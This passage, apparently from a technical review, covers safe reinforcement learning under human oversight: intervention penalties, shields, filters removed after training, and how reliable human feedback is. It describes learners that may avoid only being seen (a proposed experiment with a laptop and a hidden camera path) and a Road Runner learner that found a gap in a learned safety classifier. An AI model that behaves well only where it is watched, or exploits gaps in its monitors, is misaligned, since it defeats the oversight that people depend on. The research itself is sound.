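Pronovost and colleagues did not test human supervisors, because people's interventions are hard to control precisely enough to check the theory. This was sensible for testing the geometry, but it leaves open how informative human interventions are. The choice of simulated supervisor can also change which method looks best. When Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods, adding corrections to a replay buffer did better under random interventions, while imitation did better under a supervisor that reacted to single bad actions.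 Only a supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as real people.

With four real supervisors, RLIF failed to learn two simulated tasks within 8,000 and 12,000 steps. HIL-SERL, which has a task reward and no intervention penalty, failed too, so the cause may be the short training time rather than the penalty. The experiment also can't show whether a robot learned to avoid harm or to avoid attention, because the experiment included no harmful behaviour that the supervisors couldn't see.

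A better test would build all three possibilities into the task. For example, a robot arm could carry full cups to a tray, with a laptop on the table. The two quickest paths pass over the laptop, but the supervisor's camera shows only one of them. A slower path avoids the laptop. One cup stands beside the laptop, and the arm can pick it up safely if it moves carefully. The supervisor would have only a stop button. After training, the researchers would disable the button and measure what the arm does unsupervised.

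| What the arm learned to avoid | Stops in training | Trips over the laptop, visible path | Trips over the laptop, hidden path | Fetches the cup beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying cups over the laptop | fall | fall | fall | yes |
| Being seen doing so | fall | fall | persist or rise | yes |
| The area around the laptop | fall | fall | fall | no |

Many studies report the number of stops as a sign of progress, but it would fall in every row. The other measurements would distinguish the outcomes.

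Each supervisor should train separate versions of the arm with the penalty alone, the penalty and a task reward, the penalty and a starting policy, and all three. A version with the task reward and starting policy but no penalty is also needed to show whether the penalty contributes anything. Half the supervisors should get a second camera that shows the hidden path, to vary how informative their stops are without asking anyone to behave unnaturally.

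The researchers would also have to write down when supervisors should intervene, since this can change the result. Zhao and colleagues told their operator to guide the first three to five attempts completely. In later attempts, if the robot deviated severely, the operator was to leave it alone until time ran out. These instructions suited their task reward, but an intervention penalty would fall on the early attempts and not on the worst failures.

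The penalty's position in the recording needs the same care. *ROVE* (2026) trains a humanoid robot from human takeovers and places the penalty after the short period when the operator is adapting to the robot. With other settings unchanged, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered the success rate at erasing a whiteboard from 65% to 50%.

With eight supervisors and five versions, the experiment would need 40 training runs, fewer than the 48 in the study with four supervisors. The length of the runs is a bigger obstacle. RIFT's simulated experiments ran for 2.5 million steps each. At ten steps per second, a person would need nearly 70 hours to supervise one. The arm would need a good starting policy and a much faster learning algorithm.

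The result is uncertain because the geometry assumes that a policy can behave differently in every state, whereas a neural network may generalize from one path to a similar one. Stops on the visible path could therefore also teach the arm to avoid the laptop on the hidden path. If that happened reliably across supervisors, and the arm still fetched the cup beside the laptop, penalties would teach more than the theory guarantees. If the arm instead started crossing the laptop on the hidden path, and avoided doing so only with supervisors who had the second camera, it would have learned where people were watching.

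## Whether the learner stays safe when the block is wrong or removed

Disabling the stop button after training, as in the laptop experiment, shows whether a learner has become safe or only behaved well because someone was stopping it. This test is especially important for hard limits, because a working shield keeps the learner from experiencing the consequences of a bad action and may give the learner no reason to stop choosing it. If engineers switch the shield off, or if it has a gap, safety depends on the policy alone.

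### Human blocking in three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) tested whether a program could learn an Atari game without a single catastrophe, defined as an action that the overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. For 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the learner received a penalty in place of its reward.

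The system recorded each proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. The team then trained a neural network on these records to imitate the person's decisions. This classifier replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The team set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe if possible, even if it also blocked some harmless actions.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with blocking |
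|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | moving up | no catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | the same move without firing | no catastrophes |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | the learner chose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, learners caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The team had chosen catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game.

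A person blocked a comparison learner's catastrophic actions only at first. After that, the learner still lost points for catastrophes, but nothing prevented them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return unsupervised learners had achieved in an episode, so no later reward could make up for it. In Space Invaders, reward clipping made a penalty that large impossible. The comparison learner caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but it never stopped causing them in any of the games. It also earned less reward than the learner that stayed blocked.

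### Forgetting rare penalties

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked learner in Pong still proposed a catastrophic move. These proposals show what it would have done without the block. They varied whether the network kept learning, and whether it sampled its moves from its policy or always took the most probable one.

| Network | Choice of moves | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
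|---|---|---|
| Still learning | random | 0.012 |
| Still learning | most probable | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off | random | 0.003 |
| Learning switched off | most probable | 0 |

The attempts fell only when the team switched learning off, which suggests that the learner was forgetting the penalty. Once the learner avoids the bottom of the screen, it stops receiving the penalty. But each update still changes parameters that the network uses in many situations, so the probability of the bad move can drift upwards until the learner tries it again. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, this probability kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

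Raising λ probably wouldn't fix this, because the penalty was already larger than anything the learner could gain. Keeping old penalties in the training data might help more. The Pong learner used an algorithm without a replay buffer, whereas HIL-SERL stores human interventions in a separate buffer and keeps sampling them. Saunders and colleagues did not test such a buffer. Engineers could also switch learning off, but the probability varies so much that the result may depend on when they do it.

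*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern in a grid world with lava. The learner without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training, so its reward didn't show that it had become safe.

### A gap in the Road Runner classifier

In Road Runner, the programmed reward encouraged the learner to get past the block. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, and a learner that hasn't mastered the second level can earn more points that way. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the learner learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier didn't block this, presumably because the position was unlike its training examples. Deaths rose almost to the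 level of a learner without oversight.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The Pong classifier, by contrast, also blocked every catastrophe by learners it had not been trained on, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A few examples were enough to describe the zone because it is always in the same place, whereas there are many ways to die in Road Runner.

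A classifier that learned from stops at the school's front gate would be in a similar position to the Road Runner classifier. The delivery robot's reward would still favour passing the school, so training would reinforce any approach the classifier failed to recognise. A low number of incidents early in training is therefore weak evidence that the block has no gaps, because the learner may not have found them yet.

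### The labour of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate how long a person has to watch with the formula

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time needed to judge one frame, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of frames the person has to watch for each example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

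The ratio ρ was this low only because an untrained learner often heads for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, the learner had mostly stopped doing so, and catastrophic proposals made up about one frame in 100,000. If the person had started with a learner that was already this careful, the calculation would have been

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 110 days

That is 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days, to teach a classifier one simple rule. The safer the learner is at the start, the longer a person has to watch to collect the same number of examples of dangerous actions. This is a problem for robots that start from a competent policy, which speeds up training but makes dangerous actions rarer.

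In Space Invaders, examples ran out in another way. After a person blocked the learner from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it incurred no penalty. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 70 hours of labelling to see it shoot at the other two barriers, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen instead.

Even so, the classifier saved a lot of work. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that a person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in 4 hours. At that rate, watching all 5 million training frames would have taken 500 hours, although the paper gives 125.

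The team considered the method impractical for harder games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. The team suggested having the learner seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the learner reaches an unfamiliar situation. They also suggested asking people to explain what makes an action catastrophic.

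### What to record when a shield replaces an action

Forgetting is harmless as long as a reliable block stays in place, but engineers may still want the learner to propose safe actions by itself. Whether it learns to do so depends on what the system records when it replaces a blocked action.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the last junction before the school. The door is 10 steps away by the road past the school and 22 by the other road. Whenever the robot proposes the turn towards the school, the shield sends it down the other road.

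| What the system records | Learned value of turning towards the school | Learned value of the other road |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed turn, no penalty | −22 | −22 |
| The proposed turn, with a penalty of 1 | −23 | −22 |
| Only the road the robot took | no data | −22 |
| Both, with a penalty of 1 for the proposal | −23 | −22 |

Without a penalty, the robot has no reason to prefer either proposal, because both lead down the same road. If the system records only the road taken, the robot's estimate of the turn's value stays where it started. If that estimate is zero, the robot will keep proposing the turn. Recording only the executed action was the right choice for safe interruptibility, where engineers wanted the learner to ignore overrides, but here they want it to learn from them.

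A penalty of 1 is enough in this example, while the intervention penalty for the same 12-step shortcut had to exceed 60. The shield catches every proposal rather than one in five, and it has already removed the gain from the shortcut, so the penalty only has to make proposing the shortcut slightly worse than not proposing it.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared these four ways of recording on a simulated drone and an inverted pendulum, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. Every shield prevented all violations. On the drone, the main test, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. These learners even earned more reward on average than learners without a shield.

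Recording the executed action helped when the shield chose the safe action closest to the one the learner proposed, but did harm when the shield picked a safe action at random. The harm was clearest with PPO, which is on-policy, because a random replacement may be an action that the current policy would rarely choose. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only with off-policy methods. They warn that a penalty may need more careful tuning in other environments, or may fail because the learner exploits the reward.

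The penalty can also grow with how far the proposal was from being safe. If a shield limits a car to 10 metres per second, proposals of 11 and 30 both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell that 11 was nearly acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing. A larger penalty for 30 lets the learner tell the two apart.

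### Removing the filter

The benchmark shows how learners perform behind a shield. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, also removed the shield after training. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. Their safety filter checked each command to the rotors and, if necessary, replaced it with the closest one that would keep the drone within the limits. During training, the drone received

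reward − α × (size of the correction)²

A perfect flight would earn 250 points. The table shows the average returns, without the penalties, over five training runs.

| Training | Return with filter | Return with filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
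| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With α at 0.1 or 1, the drones lost at least 85% of their return when the filter was removed. They had learned to fly with its corrections and could hardly follow the course without them. At α = 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, but returns varied much more between flights without it.

However, all the drones broke the limits once the filter was off, even if they earned a good return. They did so less often with a larger α. The course encouraged violations because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone had to leave the area to follow the line exactly. The drones trained without a filter earned more when nothing enforced the limits, just as the delivery robot earns more by driving past the school.

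Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that engineers should keep the filter even if they penalise corrections. With the filter in place, α = 1 gave the best result, but choosing α = 10 would lower the return by less than 2% and leave a drone that can still fly if the filter fails. That seems a small loss, although the drone still can't be trusted to stay within the limits without the filter.

Learners other than this drone can also become dependent. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) covers 880 learners in 88 configurations and finds that some came to depend on the safety block they had trained with. Configurations with a penalty were the most effective at producing safe learners. The study also concludes that a well-designed reward generally matters more for producing them than preventing unsafe exploration does.

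A learner's dependence on the block can also be useful if the block is permanent. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that decide how long to wait before sending the next command. With a shield, they needed fewer control steps per episode than controllers trained without one, by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. The reward alone could not reproduce this reduction, because the shield made longer waits safe.

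Researchers differ on whether the block has to stay after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says engineers can discard a shield once the learner has found an optimal policy, but recommends keeping it if that policy has no safety guarantee. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says it is critical to use the same filter in training and operation, because its robots learn to cooperate with the filter. The proof by Oh and colleagues also relies on a permanent filter. Because the filter handles safety, the policy can be optimized for the task alone, and the proof does not require the policy to be safe without the filter.

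Whether the learner stays safe after the shield is removed depends on whether the programmed reward also favours safe behaviour. If entering lava ends the episode and forfeits the remaining reward, the best policy avoids lava with or without a shield, and a learner that has found this policy may not need one. The delivery robot's programmed reward, however, favours the short route. If the company removed the shield and let the robot keep learning without a penalty, the robot would eventually try the turn towards the school, find that it saves 12 steps, and go back to using it.

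### Replacing the human with a learned intervener

Robotics researchers have recently tried to hand most interventions to a program, mainly to save labour. UniIntervene, which Deng and colleagues presented in June 2026, looks for attempts that have stalled rather than for dangerous actions. It estimates from camera images how much of the task is done, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then compares the progress over the last eight steps with an expected gain of 0.005 per step:

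R = (1 − V_t) Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔV_{t−i}), for i = 0, 1, …, 7

V_t is the current estimate, and ΔV is its change at each step. A neural network predicts R, and the system takes over when the prediction is zero or higher. If the estimate has been stuck at 0.3, for example, R is about 0.02 and the system intervenes. If it has been rising by 0.01 per step, R is negative and the robot continues. To recover, the system searches a memory of earlier attempts for a similar failure and steers the robot towards a more advanced state from that attempt.

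UniIntervene reduced human interventions by 57%, from 34.3% of training steps under HIL-SERL to 14.6%, with a drop on all five tasks. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 100 test trials per method, that improvement could be chance.

On the two tasks where the team examined it closely, the system's stall detection had an F1 score of 0.88, which combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of necessary interventions that were caught. If the two shares were equal, the system would have missed about one necessary intervention in eight. That error rate is acceptable when a miss wastes a few seconds on a towel task, but a classifier that has to prevent every catastrophe would need to be far more reliable. The score also doesn't measure agreement with human judgement, because the labels came from rules applied to the estimated progress.

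Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the system may intervene too early or too late if it estimates progress poorly, and that its memory may not cover unfamiliar failures. They keep a person available for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar situations. The Road Runner classifier failed in an unfamiliar situation of this kind.

UniIntervene's rules for intervening stay fixed while the robot improves. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues presented UniIntervene++, which learns during training what should control the robot. It can leave control with the robot's own policy, steer the arm back to a demonstrated path, or run a programmed plan for the task. It learns the value of each option from the task reward, minus small penalties for using assistance.

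| Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

A fixed intervener can fail, as AutoSERL did when using a single demonstration to recover. In one attempt, the gripper closed without picking up a ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but didn't reopen the gripper, so the robot moved to the target without the ring. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again.

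The 0.77% figure covers only human intervention. Some form of assistance controlled the robot for 56.04% of training steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL. Most of this help came from programs, which also need human work. When the team removed the programmed plans, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. The 0.77% figure also leaves out the time a person spends standing by, which was the main burden on people in the Atari study.

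Comparisons between studies also need care, because the operator or the set-up evidently has a large influence on how much human control a method needs. On the whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of steps in the June paper and 63.1% in the October one.

UniIntervene++ also regularly tests what the robot can do without help. In each probe, the policy controls the arm alone for a set number of steps, and it passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far. Probes get longer after several passes and shorter after a safety failure. On a ring-moving task, the policy's success rate rose from zero to 88% during training, while its share of control rose from 36% to 91%. The team didn't test how much the probes contributed to these gains.

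Probes with the block off are reasonable when failure means a dropped ring and a person can still step in. If a single failure would be unacceptable, engineers can leave the block on and count the unsafe actions the learner proposes, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong. But this count covers only the situations the learner reaches with the block on. Once the block is removed, one bad action can lead to situations the learner has never experienced, where its earlier record is of little use in predicting what it will do.

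## How reliable rare human signals are

An intervention penalty works only if people step in because of something the learner did. Imitation requires corrections that are better than the learner's own actions, and a classifier that blocks dangerous moves requires that people vetoed the moves that were dangerous. Studies of people training robots and programs suggest that these assumptions only partly hold.

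### Praise, blame and a moving standard

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning, and the participants could send it a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie could do the task, so good behaviour can't explain this bias. Some said they believed Sophie would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on punishment because a Q-learner shows no visible reaction to a single negative reward.

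Participants also used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. They could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie hadn't used the object yet, so they were presumably encouraging Sophie to pick it up. Q-learning credits a reward to the action just taken, so these rewards reinforced whatever Sophie had just done.

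*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people intend their rewards as points for a learner to maximise or as comments on particular actions. In two experiments with a virtual animal, one on isolated actions and one in which the animal learned over time, the feedback looked more like comments.

These comments also depend on what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. The dog's behaviour was scripted. It differed between participants in the first two episodes, but in the third every participant saw the dog take a safe but slow route. Participants rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50.

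| What the dog did in the first two episodes | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked through the forbidden cells | +9.8 |
| Took the safe but slow route | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise, even if the dog was only repeating itself. MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage:

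A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the learner's current policy would earn from state s. If an action is worth 10 and the learner usually earns 4, the trainer's feedback is +6. Once the learner always takes that action, V(s) is also 10 and the feedback is zero.

This model predicts that people give less feedback as the learner improves. Earlier studies had observed such a decline, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that tired trainers would produce the same pattern. Thomaz and colleagues expected a decline but found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they gave more rewards once they realised their feedback was helping.

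A learner that treats feedback as a fixed property of an action can learn the wrong behaviour when the trainer's standard changes. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. Later they gave it a single reward for staying still when a cylinder was also in view. This was less than TAMER predicted, so it lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still, and the robot drove forward. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any praise makes an action more likely. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers.

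The delivery robot's supervisor's standard may also shift. Someone used to seeing the robot race past the gate may let it pass at half speed, then begin to stop it at that speed once it has become normal. A robot penalized for interventions would first learn that half speed is acceptable and later that it isn't.

### What silence means

When human signals are rare, the learner mostly receives silence. In Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, a simple model shows why silence has no fixed meaning. A trainer judges whether an action was right, with a probability ε of being mistaken. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ if the action seemed right and μ₋ if it seemed wrong. The chances of silence are therefore

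after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The table shows how many training sessions in two online studies followed each strategy. It also shows how likely a trainer is to stay silent if they misjudge 5% of actions and each μ is either 0.1 or 0.9.

| Strategy | Sessions | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards right actions | 125 | 14% | 86% |
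| Responds to both | 93 | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly punishes wrong actions | 6 | 86% | 14% |
| Rarely responds | 3 | 90% | 90% |

Silence suggests that the action was wrong under the most common training strategy and means nothing under the second most common. It suggests approval only when the trainer mainly punishes mistakes, which happened in 6 of 227 sessions. A supervisor with only a stop button has to use this punishment-based strategy. These findings may matter less for stops that prevent harm, because the supervisor is then protecting someone rather than trying to teach.

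Instructions can change what silence means, but they can also make feedback less useful. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged recorded Pac-Man moves and stayed silent 30% of the time on average. The researchers then told half of them that the program would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that silence would mean it could have done better. A learner used each set of judgements to help choose its moves during training.

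| Source of the judgements | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| People without instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

When people were asked to give feedback mainly on mistakes, their feedback helped much less, especially on the second board. Fatigue probably wasn't the reason, since both groups received their instructions at the same stage and only one did clearly worse.

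Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor stops one short trip in five during the first month and one in twenty during the third, while the robot behaves as before. The supervisor may have decided that the robot is harmless, started looking up less often, or grown tired of pressing the button. In each case the average intervention penalty falls by three quarters, but only the supervisor's change of mind would justify the fall. A log of when the supervisor was watching would help identify inattention, and a Bayesian learner needs such a log anyway. The log wouldn't distinguish approval from fatigue, so someone would have to ask the supervisor.

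### Takeovers follow stalled progress

Robot training relies more on takeovers than on praise. In the study of eight supervisors mentioned earlier (Teegavarapu et al., November 2026), people took over when progress stalled rather than after a single bad action. The robots trained with HIL-SERL, and people controlled about 40,000 of the 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

To judge these steps, the researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its value function, V*, as a yardstick. Since only success earned a reward, V* rises as the robot gets closer to success. They measured progress over k steps as

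V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

Progress was lower before takeovers for every participant and on every task. The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that becomes more likely to step in when progress falls below a threshold. The version that best fitted the human data measured progress over the previous nine steps and had a threshold of −0.158, so it responded to a clear loss of progress rather than a pause.

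On held-out data, the rule based on recent progress flagged 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for the rule based on single bad actions. But people intervened at only 17.5% of the steps the first rule flagged and 11% of those the second flagged. Recent progress is therefore the better predictor, though it leaves most of the timing of interventions unexplained.

A delay between the mistake and the takeover makes it harder to work out which action caused the failure, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose a gripper misses a cup at step 20 and then hovers until the operator takes over at step 32. RLIF puts its penalty of −1 on step 31, and Res-HIL spreads its penalty over steps 29 to 31. With RLIF, the penalty reaches the missed grasp only through the critic, which discounts it at each step. At γ = 0.97, the missed grasp receives about 0.72 of the penalty,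 less than any of the hovering steps. A designer could instead place the penalty where progress began to fall, but this would require a reliable estimate of the robot's progress.

The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how long the robot would need to reach the goal after a person's action and divided this by the time it would need after the best action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. Part of the gap may be because people take over in awkward positions, where steering is harder. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control. Still, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. The corrections are useful on average, but they are a weak basis for labelling every correction as good, as Physical Intelligence does with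 its expert operators.

Reasonable corrections can also conflict with what the robot is learning. An operator may guide the gripper to the left side of an object while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. The human corrections and the final policies both succeeded in roughly 70% to 80% of attempts, but they often favoured different actions. A robot that imitates such corrections may not settle on either method.

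The study is limited because all eight participants had operated robots before, and the arm and the target started every attempt in the same positions. The participants had learned an intervention protocol and stepped in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. If the protocol told them to step in then, the main finding partly reflects their instructions. Nothing could be damaged in the simulation, so they could safely wait, whereas a safety driver who sees a car turn towards a pedestrian would react to that single action.

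### How the simulated supervisor changes the ranking

Researchers usually develop these methods with simulated supervisors, because supervising hundreds of training runs would take people too much time. When Teegavarapu and colleagues compared six methods, the ranking depended on which simulated supervisor they used. Only the supervisor that reacted to falling progress produced the same ranking as real people. With a supervisor that reacted to single bad actions, imitation appeared to work better than it did with real people.

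This is probably because a supervisor who immediately corrects each bad action provides clean examples to copy, while real people step in later and steer less well. A method tuned to the immediate supervisor may therefore perform worse than expected with real people. The exact match is unlikely to be pure chance, since six methods can be ranked in 720 ways. But the human ranking came from only four people, and small differences in success could have changed it.

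Simulated teachers can also be too strict. The Pac-Man study included one that knew a single winning strategy and marked any other move as wrong. Agents trained on its judgements had average scores of 444 and 372, lower than agents trained by people who had no instructions about silence. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people did better because they accepted several ways of winning.

### Letting reliability set the weight

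If human signals vary this much in quality, a fixed weight will be too high in some situations and too low in others. Three methods from 2026 are designed to adapt to this variation, each to a different kind of unreliability.

*GAINS*, from August, examines how consistently people time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second, between viewings of the same video. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

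The method gives a reward of 10 for success and subtracts 1 for the step before an intervention. Its critic represents the distribution of possible returns with 25 points. During training, the robot samples several actions from its policy and carries out the one with the highest average return across its worst predicted outcomes, usually the bottom 50% or 70%.

Averaging over only the worst share τ of outcomes makes uncertain interventions count for more. Suppose an action leads to a 1-point penalty with probability p and is otherwise predictable. Its average penalty is p over all outcomes, but p/τ over the worst share, as long as p is below τ. With τ = 0.5, an intervention on one attempt in five counts as 0.4 points instead of 0.2. This is sensible if the operator tends to miss real dangers, but less so if the operator often intervenes by mistake. The effect applies only to choosing actions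 during training, because the policy update uses the full average.

In a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS reached 94% success, a 44% improvement over a version of RLIF with a task reward. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and safety violations rose by an average of 28 per training run. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90% success within an hour. In the simulations, however, people chose only when to intervene, and trained programs supplied the corrections. The team didn't compare consistent with inconsistent operators, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from coping with bad timing.

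*OHP-RL*, from May, varies human influence by state. A gate between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the policy moves towards the person's action and away from the action that the person overrode. In states where someone intervened, the gate learns to match

σ(Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, policy's current action))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the robot's ordinary experience, training pushes the gate towards zero, so that human influence doesn't spread to places where nobody objected. As the policy catches up with the person, the difference shrinks and so does the gate.

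When a real robot arm had to press a bell from above, its success rate was 76% with a fixed gate of 0.5 and 100% with the learned gate. The learned gate was highest near the bell, where a sideways approach could tip the bell over. On the harder task of pushing a ball, OHP-RL succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 46% for the best alternative. Vague corrections also reduced its success less. When operators moved the arm only to a safe area instead of towards the goal, OHP-RL's success rate at moving a sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, while the rate for Zhao and colleagues' method fell from 66% to 30%.

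The gate's formula limits how much its target can vary. Success earns 1 point, so if the critic's estimates stay between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1 and the target between 0.27 and 0.73. A version with a constant target of 0.5 in the intervention states also reached 100% on the bell task, although it took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Much of the benefit may therefore come from switching human influence off outside those states.

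The critic that evaluates the person's action also learns from the programmed reward, which makes sense when the person is helping with the programmed goal. But suppose the supervisor has a good reason to steer the delivery robot onto the long route, which the critic values at −32, compared with −20 for the short one. The target for the gate is then σ(−12), or about 0.000006, so the robot would treat the justified correction as a bad one and ignore it.

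*BEE*, from September, measures reliability without asking the critic. An action for a robot arm has many dimensions, such as the movement of each joint, and an operator may correct one joint precisely and another carelessly. For each dimension i, BEE's model of human corrections predicts the corrected value âᵢ and how much people's corrections vary around it, σᵢ. It then limits the policy's average deviation from the predicted correction:

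average over i of (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

On a phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections was about three times as large in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. Because the formula squares the spread, the same deviation counts about nine times as much in the most consistent joint.

BEE succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other ways of improving the same pretrained model. The largest gain was in hanging a snack packet on a rack, where success rose from 0% with the pretrained model to 85% with BEE. Using a single limit for all dimensions instead of separate ones did not change success at phone charging, which was already near its maximum, but considerably lowered success on the snack task.

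Consistent corrections can still be wrong. If an operator makes the same mistake every time, BEE would hold the robot closely to it. The estimated spread is also less reliable where there are few corrections, which is a drawback when people intervene rarely. Both OHP-RL and BEE need corrections that specify an action, so neither could learn from a supervisor who only has a stop button.

None of the three teams reports testing its method with a large group of supervisors. *BEE* describes a single operator and leaves multiple operators to future work. The GAINS and OHP-RL teams don't report how many people supervised training, though GAINS had two people in its video test.

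More supervisors could also create new problems. Suppose half of them steer a robot one unit to the left of an obstacle and half steer it one unit to the right. BEE's model would predict a correction of 0, straight at the obstacle, with a spread of 1. If that were the only dimension, the limit of 0.3 that the team used for phone charging would allow deviations of up to 0.55 units. Both detours deviate by 1 unit, so the limit would rule them out while allowing the path into the obstacle, which has no deviation.

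## Human feedback and automated rewards in language-model training

A robot usually has one supervisor or a few, while a chatbot can get feedback from millions of users, who have no instructions and mostly don't react. The automated reward also differs. It may come from a program that gives the language model 1 point if the finished answer passes a check and 0 if it doesn't, or from a second neural network that scores the answer on a continuous scale.

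### Which signal is dense

When a program checks a maths answer or runs tests on code, every answer gets a reward, but only at the end, so the reward is sparse in the same way as a robot's reward for success. It may also fail to separate good answers from bad ones. Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If the checker rejects every answer to a hard problem, it gives them all the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

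Ratings from users are usually much rarer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. GRPO can't make much direct use of these hearts because it compares several answers to the same prompt, and a user normally sees only one. Companies therefore often train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would react, and use it to score every answer, so the language model gets constant feedback even though people rarely give any.

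In code completion, human feedback is more frequent than automated reward. A developer accepts or ignores each suggestion within seconds, which provides a human signal at nearly every step, while automated tests can rarely evaluate half a line of code.

### How normalisation changes the weights

GRPO doesn't use the scores as they are. It turns each one into an advantage by comparing it with the other answers in its group:

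advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

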